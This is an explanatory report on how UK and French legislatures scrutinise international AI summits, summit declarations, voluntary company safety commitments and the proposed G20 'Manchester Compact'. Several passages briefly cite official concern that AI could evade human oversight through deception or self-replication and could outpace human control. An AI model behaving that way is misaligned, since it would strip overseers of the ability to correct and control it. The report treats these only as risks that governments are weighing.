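# How national legislatures scrutinise AI safety commitments and international AI summits

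## What AI summits produce and what powers legislatures have over it

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in 2027. Governments began the series worried that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, might help people make weapons or escape human control. They have endorsed a joint declaration at every summit, and AI companies have made promises of their own at most of them, but almost nothing in these declarations and promises is legally binding.

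Ministers and officials agree the declarations at AI summits, and companies agree their promises with the host government. A parliament usually sees the result after the summit has ended. Its job is then to find out what the government agreed to and whether anyone has done it. How much it can find out depends on the kind of document the summit produced and on what information it can compel people to provide.

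### The four summits

| Summit and host | Main text | Who endorsed it | What companies promised | What it created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 (UK) | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Ten developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models | UK AI Safety Institute; the report that became the International AI Safety Report |
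| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 (South Korea, with the UK) | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Frontier AI Safety Commitments: 16 companies, later 20 | Plan for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 (France, with India) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the UK or US | Nothing new in the statement | Public-interest AI platform; observatory on AI's energy use |
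| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 (India) | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Several voluntary platforms, such as the Trusted AI Commons |

The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies" at home, which left each country to its own approach. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration. On the summit's last day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that day's session, records a plan by ten countries, the EU and ten developers to test new models before and after release.

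The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and ministers from a wider group added a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an official copy of all the Seoul texts, does not list China under any of them. The ministers' statement is the most specific agreement on frontier risk that governments have reached in the summit series. Ministers named capabilities that would alarm them, including meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight by deception or self-replication. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and a committee that wants a concrete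 question for a minister could start by asking about their absence.

By the Paris summit, the subject had widened to jobs, energy, market concentration and access to AI in poorer countries. On safety, the governments praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 58 signatory countries, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same list in English. Three days after the summit, TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) put the number at 61. Late signatures may explain the difference, since the Élysée had told Reuters (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill) that more countries might join in the hours after the event.

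Britain and the United States rejoined the signatories at New Delhi. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists them and China among 87 countries that endorsed the declaration, along with the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. India's official total is 91. The Indian IT ministry said in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that 88 had endorsed by 21 February and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala followed. The embassy's 89 endorsers include Bangladesh but not the other two, so the totals differ only because they were counted on different dates. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain the word "safety".

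The companies' promises have shifted in a similar direction. In Seoul, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to a UK government press release. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will assess risk and when it would hold a model back. Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai signed up in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). In New Delhi, companies instead agreed to help produce evidence on how AI affects "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. They also agreed to work on evaluating models across languages and cultures, which India's IT minister called especially important for the Global South,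 according to the Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the two under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", but neither concerns catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

Nobody runs the AI summit series between summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written before the Paris summit, describes this informality as a strength so far because it let governments meet often and respond quickly. The memo still recommends a semi-permanent secretariat and interim meetings to track progress on earlier promises. Without such arrangements, each host writes a new agenda, and following up on the previous summit's text is left to whoever takes it up in each country.

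### The testing institutes and the scientific report

The longest-lived products of Bletchley are an institution and a report. The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 (AISI under both names). According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), it was the first state-backed public-interest body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The institute mainly tests new kinds of model for harmful capabilities, before and after release. It is part of a government department, not a regulator, and can access an unreleased model for what governments call pre-deployment testing only if the developer agrees. The United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, among others, set up their own institutes, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In Seoul, leaders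 declared an ambition to link such bodies in a network that would share methods and, where appropriate, information about models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

The International AI Safety Report began as a "State of the Science" study that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, with a writing team of academics and an advisory panel of representatives from participating countries. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries, and leaves policy to governments. It is useful to legislators without technical staff because it gives them a common account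 of the science that a minister cannot easily dismiss as one campaigner's opinion.

### Declarations, company promises and treaties

A summit declaration is a political statement. A government that endorses one and then ignores it has broken its word, but no court will hear a case against it. The wording reflects this. At Bletchley governments resolved, affirmed and encouraged, and in Seoul they planned and strived, often with the qualifier "as appropriate".

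A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or regulator can enforce. A company that breaks one faces embarrassment and perhaps a difficult hearing, but no fine. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer writes its own safety framework and judges for itself whether a risk has become too great. Whether companies have kept these promises is disputed.

A treaty creates duties under international law between the states that join it. States become bound by ratifying the treaty, which normally happens after they sign it. The UK Parliament's *Select Committees and future treaty scrutiny* explains that a state that has signed must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The UK government told Parliament that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but signing a declaration creates no such obligation. None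 of the four summits has produced a treaty.

A government can therefore endorse a declaration without asking its legislature. According to the UK Parliament's *Treaty* guide, the UK government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, but the rule covers only legally binding agreements. Ministers have resisted any wider duty. In a 2022 letter, Foreign Office minister Amanda Milling denied that the UK had ever had a convention that non-binding arrangements are "routinely published or submitted to parliamentary scrutiny". A former senior civil servant read the letter out in the Lords and called it "a masterpiece of elegant, obscurantist obstructionism", according to Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022).

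The form of an agreement, rather than its importance, determines whether the 21-day procedure applies, and the government chooses the form. It first put its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda into a non-binding arrangement, outside that procedure, and only later into a treaty. In the Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, a speaker said, "Everything depends on the process the Government choose to adopt". The government has a reasonable case for some freedom, because ministers agree a great many informal texts and a vote on each would slow diplomacy for little gain. In a 2024 reply that wired-gov summarised, it defended its freedom to enter even some treaties without prior scrutiny, citing agility and urgency. wired-gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* reports that the Lords International Agreements Committee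 asked in 2025 for a central register of significant non-binding instruments, with the texts sent to Parliament. This modest request would give Parliament information but no veto.

The European Union has an internal approval step, but it takes place between governments. Before the Paris summit, the member states' delegations all voted by written procedure to let the European Commission endorse the statement on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records the decision as approval of a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). The procedure ran from 5 February to the evening of 6 February.

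Governments are equally free to refuse to sign a summit statement. Britain stayed out of the Paris statement without a prior vote in Parliament, and the prime minister's spokesperson told Pineau and colleagues that the country would sign only what was in its "national interest".

### What a legislature can compel

Parliament still has ways to make the government, and sometimes the companies, account for what they did. The UK Parliament's methods are fairly typical of a parliamentary system, in which ministers sit in the legislature and need its confidence to stay in office.

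The committee inquiry is the most thorough form of scrutiny. A select committee, a group of members who examine a department or a subject, chooses its own topic without the government's permission, invites written submissions, questions witnesses and publishes a report. By convention the government replies within about two months, but it need not agree with any of the report. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness told a Lords committee that its reports on treaties might cause "some limited political embarrassment" but had "very little real power" behind them. This fairly describes the committee's formal powers, though ideas in committee reports can reappear years later. In 2018 a Lords committee on AI suggested that Britain host a global summit in London by the end of 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) includes this suggestion in the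 background to the Bletchley summit, but does not show that one led to the other.

Committees have stronger powers over oral evidence, which is the recorded public questioning of witnesses. Most Commons select committees have the power to send for "persons, papers and records", and they can formally summon a private individual who is in the UK. They cannot order a minister to attend, because only the House can order its own members, but ministers nearly always come. Officials also attend and speak for their ministers. The serious gap is that a summons has no effect abroad, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018 and sent other executives. The penalties for refusing have also weakened within the UK, and the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. When the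 political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to appear before the same committee, the Commons admonished him in 2019 and could do little else.

Between hearings, a committee's chair can write to a minister or a company and publish the exchange. Letters are not binding, but they are quick and can establish a single fact, such as whether AISI tested a particular model before release. If the recipient does not reply, the committee can make that public too.

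Any member of either House can put a written question to the government, and the answer goes on the public record. Ministers are strongly expected to reply, but they can refuse if finding the information would cost too much, and the Speaker of the Commons does not judge the quality of their answers. Questions must concern matters for which a minister is responsible. Members therefore cannot put written questions to a company, but they can ask the government what the company told AISI, and may be told that the information is commercially confidential.

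In a ministerial statement, the government decides what to announce and how to word it. The technology department reported to Parliament on Bletchley in a written statement on 9 November 2023, a week after the summit. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists among the results "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested for safety". In the chair's more loosely worded statement from the session, participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Members can only notice a difference like this if they read both. They also can't question the minister on the spot about a written statement, as they can with an oral one. If a minister offers neither, a member can ask the Speaker for an urgent question, which, if granted, brings a minister to the chamber that day.

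A debate obliges a minister to listen and reply. Most motions that follow one only express an opinion, but the Commons treats an order for papers as binding. In December 2018 the House found the government in contempt for withholding its full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the government published the advice the next day. The Commons could in principle use such an order to obtain a government's papers on a summit, but passing one requires a majority, which the government normally controls.

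The Commons has less control over spending in practice than in law. Departments cannot spend without its approval, which covers AISI's budget. But members vote on large departmental totals, they can cut a request but not increase it, and a government with a majority does not lose these votes. The funding does give committees good reason to ask what the public gets from an institute that depends on the companies' goodwill.

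Only legislation can make developers' safety promises legally binding. Parliament could require developers to publish safety frameworks or hand over models for testing, and penalise those that refuse. The obstacle is that the government largely controls the parliamentary timetable. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Rough found that by October 2026 the government had introduced no bill to do this and had not used its new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make AI safety regulations. Backbenchers can introduce their own bills, but few pass without government support.

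In a presidential system like the United States', the executive does not sit in the legislature, so there are no ministers to question on the floor. But Congress sets its own timetable, can subpoena companies based in the country, and decides spending in much finer detail.

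## Examining a government's position before a summit

A committee that wants to influence a summit declaration has to act while officials are still drafting it, because a parliament cannot amend the text once ministers have endorsed it. That can mean acting well before the summit. EU member states were already voting on whether to endorse the Paris summit's statement five days before it opened, so the wording must have been nearly final by then.

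### Getting in before the text is fixed

Timing is the main difficulty. The UK government usually takes two months to reply to a committee's report, so a report published less than two months before a summit may not get a reply until the summit is over. A committee that also wants to question a minister about the reply needs to allow three or four months. A new inquiry can take even longer. A committee with an inquiry already under way can publish an interim report in time for the summit and finish the rest later.

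The committee also needs to know what the government plans to discuss. It can ask for the draft agenda, the invitation list and the government's objectives, and individual members can support the request with written questions. Ministers may reasonably withhold what they would settle for, since revealing it would weaken them in negotiations, but they can still state their aims. The UK government already publishes its objectives before it negotiates a new free trade agreement, and a committee could ask for the same before an AI summit.

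Ministers endorse the declaration, but officials and special envoys negotiate most of it. Rishi Sunak, prime minister in 2023, appointed the technology investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black to prepare the Bletchley summit. In the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, each leader has a personal representative called a sherpa. These negotiators know which sentences other countries are resisting. They won't criticise the government's policy in public, but they can tell a committee who has seen a draft and when the wording is likely to be final.

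Finally, the committee should write down beforehand what would count as success. For example, it could say that the declaration should contain the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, which anyone could check by reading the text. "The summit should promote safe AI" is too vague to be useful because any declaration would pass. Precise demands are easier for a government to reject and may leave the committee with a list of failures, but they also make it harder for a minister to redefine success afterwards.

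### Britain before Bletchley

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its AI inquiry on 20 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and months before Sunak announced a summit in June 2023. By then the committee had already gathered evidence, which grew to include more than 100 written submissions and testimony from 24 witnesses. It published its early findings in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) on 31 August.

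The committee identified twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet. Three concern harm to individuals: bias, loss of privacy and faked material that misrepresents people. Two concern the data and computing power that only a few organisations hold. Five cover models whose results cannot be explained, whether developers should have to open their code, copyright, liability for harm, and jobs. The last two are international coordination and the "existential" challenge, which the committee worded cautiously, saying that some people think AI is a major threat to human life and that, if that is possible, governance needs to protect national security.

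The committee wanted the summit to base its discussions on the twelve challenges, and it wanted invitations to go to as wide a range of countries as possible. It also wanted a forum in which liberal democracies could protect each other against states and groups that would misuse AI. At home, it called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the speech that lists the government's planned laws.

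Sunak had already lowered expectations for the summit in July 2023, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees and is the only committee that regularly questions a prime minister. His caution was reasonable for a new kind of meeting whose guest list was still open, but it also made the summit easier to present as a success later. When a prime minister lowers expectations, members can ask what the minimum acceptable result would be and later judge the summit against the answer, even if it sets a modest standard.

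The summit matched some of the committee's requests, though it is hard to credit the committee for this. The government invited a wide range of participants, and China attended. A smaller group, without China, agreed on model testing. This group somewhat resembled the forum the committee had proposed, but it dealt with testing rather than mutual protection. The committee had less success with its twelve challenges. On 4 September, four days after the report came out, the government published objectives for the summit that concentrated on frontier AI. The summit's declaration mentioned bias and privacy only briefly, and the King's Speech that November contained no AI bill.

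By publishing late, the committee may have lost its best chance to influence the government's position. Members had agreed the text by 19 July but did not publish it until six weeks later, during the summer recess. By then it was slightly out of date, since it gave the summit's date as "November or December" when the government had announced the exact days a week earlier. The government normally has two months to reply, and that period ended on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. If the committee had published in July, ministers could have read the twelve challenges while they were still settling their objectives.

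### France before Paris

The French Parliament has a permanent office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, OPECST, made up of 18 members of the National Assembly and 18 senators. Members of the far-right National Rally, the conservative Republicans and the Socialists wrote its AI report, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), so no party could easily dismiss it as a rival's work. They submitted it to the two houses on 28 and 29 November 2024 with 18 recommendations, five of them meant for the Paris summit.

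| Recommendation for the summit | What happened at Paris |
|---|---|
| Recognise that AI raises issues of many kinds, and give up an approach based only on risks | Met: the statement covers jobs, energy, market concentration and access as well as safety |
| Place the global governance of AI under one organisation, the UN | Not met: the statement notes work at the UN alongside that of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and others |
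| Begin a framework for global regulation, drawing on the work of the OECD and the EU | Not met: the statement refers to existing frameworks but sets no common rules |
| Announce a European programme of cooperation on AI, including at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain | Partly met: the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment across the whole EU |
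| Involve Parliament, through OPECST, in organising the summit | No sign of it in the statement, which lists governments, companies, researchers and civil society among the participants but not parliaments |

The first recommendation follows from the report's view of the science. Sabatou and colleagues thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, was possible but not certain, and that a threat to human existence was even less likely. Their view differed somewhat from the Bletchley approach and was close to that of President Emmanuel Macron's office, which had already planned a summit about work, culture and public-interest AI as well as safety. The summit met this recommendation more fully than the others because Macron's office needed the least persuasion on it.

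No host could have carried out the second and third recommendations alone. Other governments would have had to give up their preferred forums or accept common rules, and only ten weeks remained to convince them. France could have granted the fifth on its own, and it was also the easiest to check. But it was a request to help organise the summit, and it came late, after months of preparation.

The French constitution also made follow-up harder. Deputies brought down Michel Barnier's government less than a week after OPECST submitted the report, so the ministers who received it soon left office. The summit still went ahead because the president was in charge of it, and his special envoy, Anne Bouverot, led the preparations. The president does not answer to Parliament, whereas in Britain a committee can at least put its demands to the prime minister in person.

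The National Assembly's foreign affairs committee held a hearing just before the summit. By then, deputies could get France's aims on the record but had little prospect of changing a text that other governments were already approving. Such a hearing is mainly useful afterwards, when members can compare what they heard with what the summit produced. The French Parliament held another hearing after the summit.

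### Britain before the 2027 G20

The G20 is not part of the AI summit series, but the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement. He was already planning this by September 2026, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain takes over the presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026, and the leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027. This gives Parliament much more time to examine the government's position than it had before Bletchley.

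On 22 September, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing, along with questions that members might ask. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included the question "Which common international requirements should be mandatory?" Advance notice lets companies rehearse their answers, but it also means their witnesses have no excuse for saying they need to check.

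At the hearing on 13 October, members first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then immediately put that evidence to the four companies. AISI and senior government officials appeared last. The committee described this sequence in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Other committees could copy it, because the companies had to respond to specific allegations from people who knew their work, and the officials had to respond to both the former employees and the companies.

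The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. It deals mainly with domestic law and identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. But the committee thought that Britain might also need an international convention, because most of the advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Alongside the report, it issued an open call for written evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to bring about "a global convention on AI safety and security".

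The next day Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked in a written question which aspects of AI security the government would prioritise in its G20 presidency. She named three possibilities, including the use of AI in cyber attacks. A Foreign Office minister replied on 27 November, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), without choosing among them. The minister said that AI would be "at the heart" of the presidency and that the government would share full details of its priorities after Miami.

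MPs learned much more three days later, when Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee. He said the speed and nature of a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday showed that the attackers had used AI tools. He also read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. According to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

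In its 2023 interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned against viewing AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Burnham, by contrast, told MPs that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer.

Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same afternoon, calls them guardrails and names the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact". In summary, they are:

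1. **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency:** developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks:** outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good:** the public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

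Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", but the published guardrail leaves this out. An expert who works inside a company sees far more than one who receives a finished model, so members have good reason to ask whether the government still intends to embed experts in the labs.

None of the guardrails is precise enough yet to serve as a test. The first does not specify whether a government could step in or only the developer. The second promises quick reporting but sets no deadline, although the same press release promises a domestic law requiring organisations to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. A committee could ask why the compact should not set a deadline too. The value of the third depends on who chooses the experts and whether a company can censor what they publish.

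Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee and sits on the Liaison Committee, raised this last point at the hearing. In his published record of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he observed that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI in safety work. He asked whether the leading companies would accept the four principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to them directly, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but companies that want intervention in general may still resist particular rules.

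Byrne also said that the principles echoed "a lot of" those in his committee's report. The two overlap on independent verification and incident reporting, but the committee also wanted protection for whistleblowers and legal powers to access models and halt their deployment, none of which appear among the guardrails. Burnham himself credited AISI, the companies and other leaders. He had told the chair at the start of the session that he had "something significant to say about AI", so Byrne's question prompted an announcement he had already prepared.

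The hearing still gave Parliament more than the written answer had. It produced a public list of aims a year before the Manchester summit. The press release added a promise that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, so members can check within weeks whether it has been kept. They also have a domestic reason to follow the negotiations, because the government wants international agreement before it introduces a UK AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

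### Whether a G20 deal is attainable

The main doubt concerns the United States and China. G20 leaders normally agree their declarations by consensus, so a single large member can block or weaken a text. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs both countries on board. American support looks difficult to win. In *'Rise to this moment'*, Stan (2026) described Burnham's goal in September as global rules that President Donald Trump rejects. After Trump met President Xi Jinping of China later that month, analysts told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the two countries shared a risk from AI but that competition loomed.

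The timetable is also in doubt. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists internal disagreements, pressure from technology companies and very tight deadlines among the obstacles. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) suspects, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his schedule could shift dramatically.

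Supporters of the plan can reply that it requires less than critics assume. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The four guardrails fit the narrower description fairly well, since none requires a country to slow down. Burnham also seems to be looking for language the White House can accept, since he took care to attribute the word "guardrails" to Trump.

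Another possible answer is to begin with middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Such a group could agree on how to test models and report incidents, and perhaps apply the results to products sold in its markets. It could not directly control what happens inside American and Chinese laboratories, where Burnham's warning about self-improving AI applies most.

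A G20 text on AI therefore looks attainable, but a demanding one looks much less likely. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention safety. A committee preparing for Manchester should set tests for the compact's content and give less weight to the number of signatures.

### How the three cases compare

| Case | Time from report to summit | What the committee asked for | Effect |
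|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Nine weeks | Twelve subjects for discussion, wide invitations and a forum for democracies | Wide invitations; the agenda concentrated on frontier AI instead |
| France, 2024–25 | Ten and a half weeks | Five proposals, two of them beyond the host's power | One met, where the host already agreed; one partly met |
| UK, 2026 | About a year | Detailed domestic measures; evidence on a convention, but no terms for one yet | Overlap with the prime minister's guardrails on two points; outcome open |

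Neither completed case shows a committee changing a host government's mind. Where the summit gave members what they wanted, the government was already moving in that direction or had its own reasons. The French proposals failed despite being precise, because the most ambitious ones depended on other countries. The twelve challenges the British committee listed in 2023 were realistic subjects for a summit, but the committee did not say what governments should agree about any of them.

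The business committee has time to avoid both mistakes, though it has not yet said what a convention should contain. Its term, "convention", is also more demanding than the prime minister's "compact". A convention is normally a treaty, which Parliament would examine before ratification, while a compact may be only another political statement. Members could ask now which of the two Burnham intends. The government's reply to the committee's November report is due in January 2027, and members could question the British sherpa in the spring. If they then publish their terms for an agreement by July, the government's reply should arrive before the leaders meet in Manchester.

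## Questioning ministers about what a summit achieved

Ministers who attend a summit usually call it a success, and at first a parliament has little other information about it. A phrase like "landmark agreement" is too vague to check, so members can ask who agreed, what they agreed to do, by when, and what will happen if they don't do it. There are usually no consequences for failing to do it, but it is still worth getting a minister to say so on the record.

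British or French legislators questioned their government after each of the four AI summits. A few of their questions produced answers that anyone could later check, but many others allowed the witness to change the subject.

### After Bletchley

*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript of a session the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held on 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit closed. The witnesses were Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit for Sunak, and Emran Mian, the science department's director general for digital technologies. About half of the 103 questions were about domestic regulation. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, thought the summit was a success but told PoliticsHome (2024) that the government still had to answer some fundamental questions about its own approach.

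Clark asked Clifford what the summit had accomplished. Clifford said its biggest achievement was putting AI safety on the international agenda, and admitted that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have settled for that. He then listed four more specific outcomes. The table sorts them by the four questions above, using his evidence and the summit's own texts.

| Outcome | Who agreed | To do what | By when | If they don't |
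|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Work together on the risks of frontier AI | No date | Nothing |
| "State of the Science" report | The same countries | Nominate experts to summarise the science | Before the Seoul summit | Nothing |
| Testing agreement | Ten countries, the EU and nine companies | Test the next models for extreme risks | Before their release, probably in 2024 | Nothing |
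| Two more summits | South Korea and France | Host summits on AI safety | In about six and twelve months | Nothing |

The last column draws most on questions from Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, who asked, "Is the Bletchley declaration binding?" Clifford replied that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. In theory, he said, the companies that had agreed to testing "can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though the government believed they had agreed in good faith. This was the clearest answer of the session. When the junior minister Scully (2023) gave Parliament the government's own account in a written statement the next day, he did not mention that the testing agreement was voluntary.

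Butler also asked whether the developers would give the government full access to their models. Clifford said the government had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and would test each model in the form the public would use. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, asked whether a model might learn from the testers' questions. Clifford said the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version. But the government was still negotiating the detailed access agreements with three leading companies, and nobody asked when it expected to finish.

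When Clark asked how many companies had signed up, Clifford said nine. The chair's statement from the summit records ten developers, perhaps because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately.

Aaron Bell, another Conservative, asked why China had endorsed the declaration but not the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the government had always meant to discuss testing among "like-minded" countries. On the second day, Sunak chaired those countries' meeting with the companies, while China attended a separate meeting on the scientific report, chaired by the Secretary of State. Clifford said the meetings were split because the countries in Sunak's meeting had long cooperated on security, and because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China.

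Anyone could check the second reason, and Bell pointed out that the situation might change. By March 2025 French deputies were discussing a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly matched the best American ones at a much lower cost. Bell also asked what China had said about testing. Clifford replied that he was no expert, described China's domestic rules as stricter than anything in the West, and thought China unlikely ever to join the same testing regime. The committee learned why China was absent from the meeting, but not whether anyone had asked it to do something similar at home.

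Clark then asked which points had been hardest to agree. Clifford would not describe the negotiations, but he named three arguments that the summit had left open:

- **Open-source models:** supporters value being able to inspect and adapt them, while opponents fear that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is public.
- **The meaning of "safety":** governments disagreed about whether it should include bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects.
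- **Market concentration:** only a few companies, in the United States, London and China, could afford to build the largest models, which left the place of poorer countries unclear.

This was a good question because it gave the committee a list to compare with later declarations. For example, the Paris statement addressed the third argument by covering market concentration and access.

Bell also asked whether the next two summits would deal with safety or with AI more widely. Clifford said that the hosts would decide, but that both had accepted "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit". France held an "AI Action Summit", fifteen months after Bletchley instead of twelve. A member who had the 2023 transcript could have asked ministers when they learned that France had changed the summit's focus, and whether they had objected.

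Mian answered less directly. When Butler asked whether the new AI Safety Institute was fully operational, he said he would not call it that, but then described several senses in which it was. She also asked for the presentations the institute had given at the summit, and he offered to "take that away". Later he told Clark that the data protection regulator already had the powers it needed to deal with AI. Clark asked three times to see the department's assessment before Mian said "Okay", without giving a date. Clark was right to persist, since a department that says it has made an assessment should be able to produce it. He then asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes, meaning convincing AI fakes of real people, from disrupting an election. Mian first discussed how common deepfakes were and, when Clark pressed him, said he had no answer yet.

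Mian was an official, so he could explain current policy but not announce a new one. Clark acknowledged this and said the Secretary of State had agreed to appear later. Officials can still give dates, though. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked whether the government would respond to its consultation on AI regulation before Christmas, and Mian said the Secretary of State hoped to publish the response that year. It came out in February 2024, a short delay that was easy to prove because Crouch had asked about the timing.

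### After Seoul

Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, reported to the Commons on the Seoul summit on 23 May 2024, the day after it ended. Sunak had called a general election the day before, so this was one of the last sittings of that Parliament. The whole exchange is in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) in Hansard, the official record of debates.

Sir Chris Bryant, who replied for Labour, asked eighteen questions in a single speech, several of them excellent. He asked what legal force the planned risk thresholds would have in the UK, whether the companies had kept their promises from Bletchley, whether they had shared their models with the AI Safety Institute before release, and whether China had signed the ministers' statement. But a member normally gets only one turn after a ministerial statement, so Bhatti could choose which questions to answer. He spent much of his reply on AI in the health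 service. He conceded that the agreements were voluntary but did not say whether China had signed, whether the companies had shared their models or what legal force the thresholds would have. Bryant might have learned more if he had asked only one or two of these questions.

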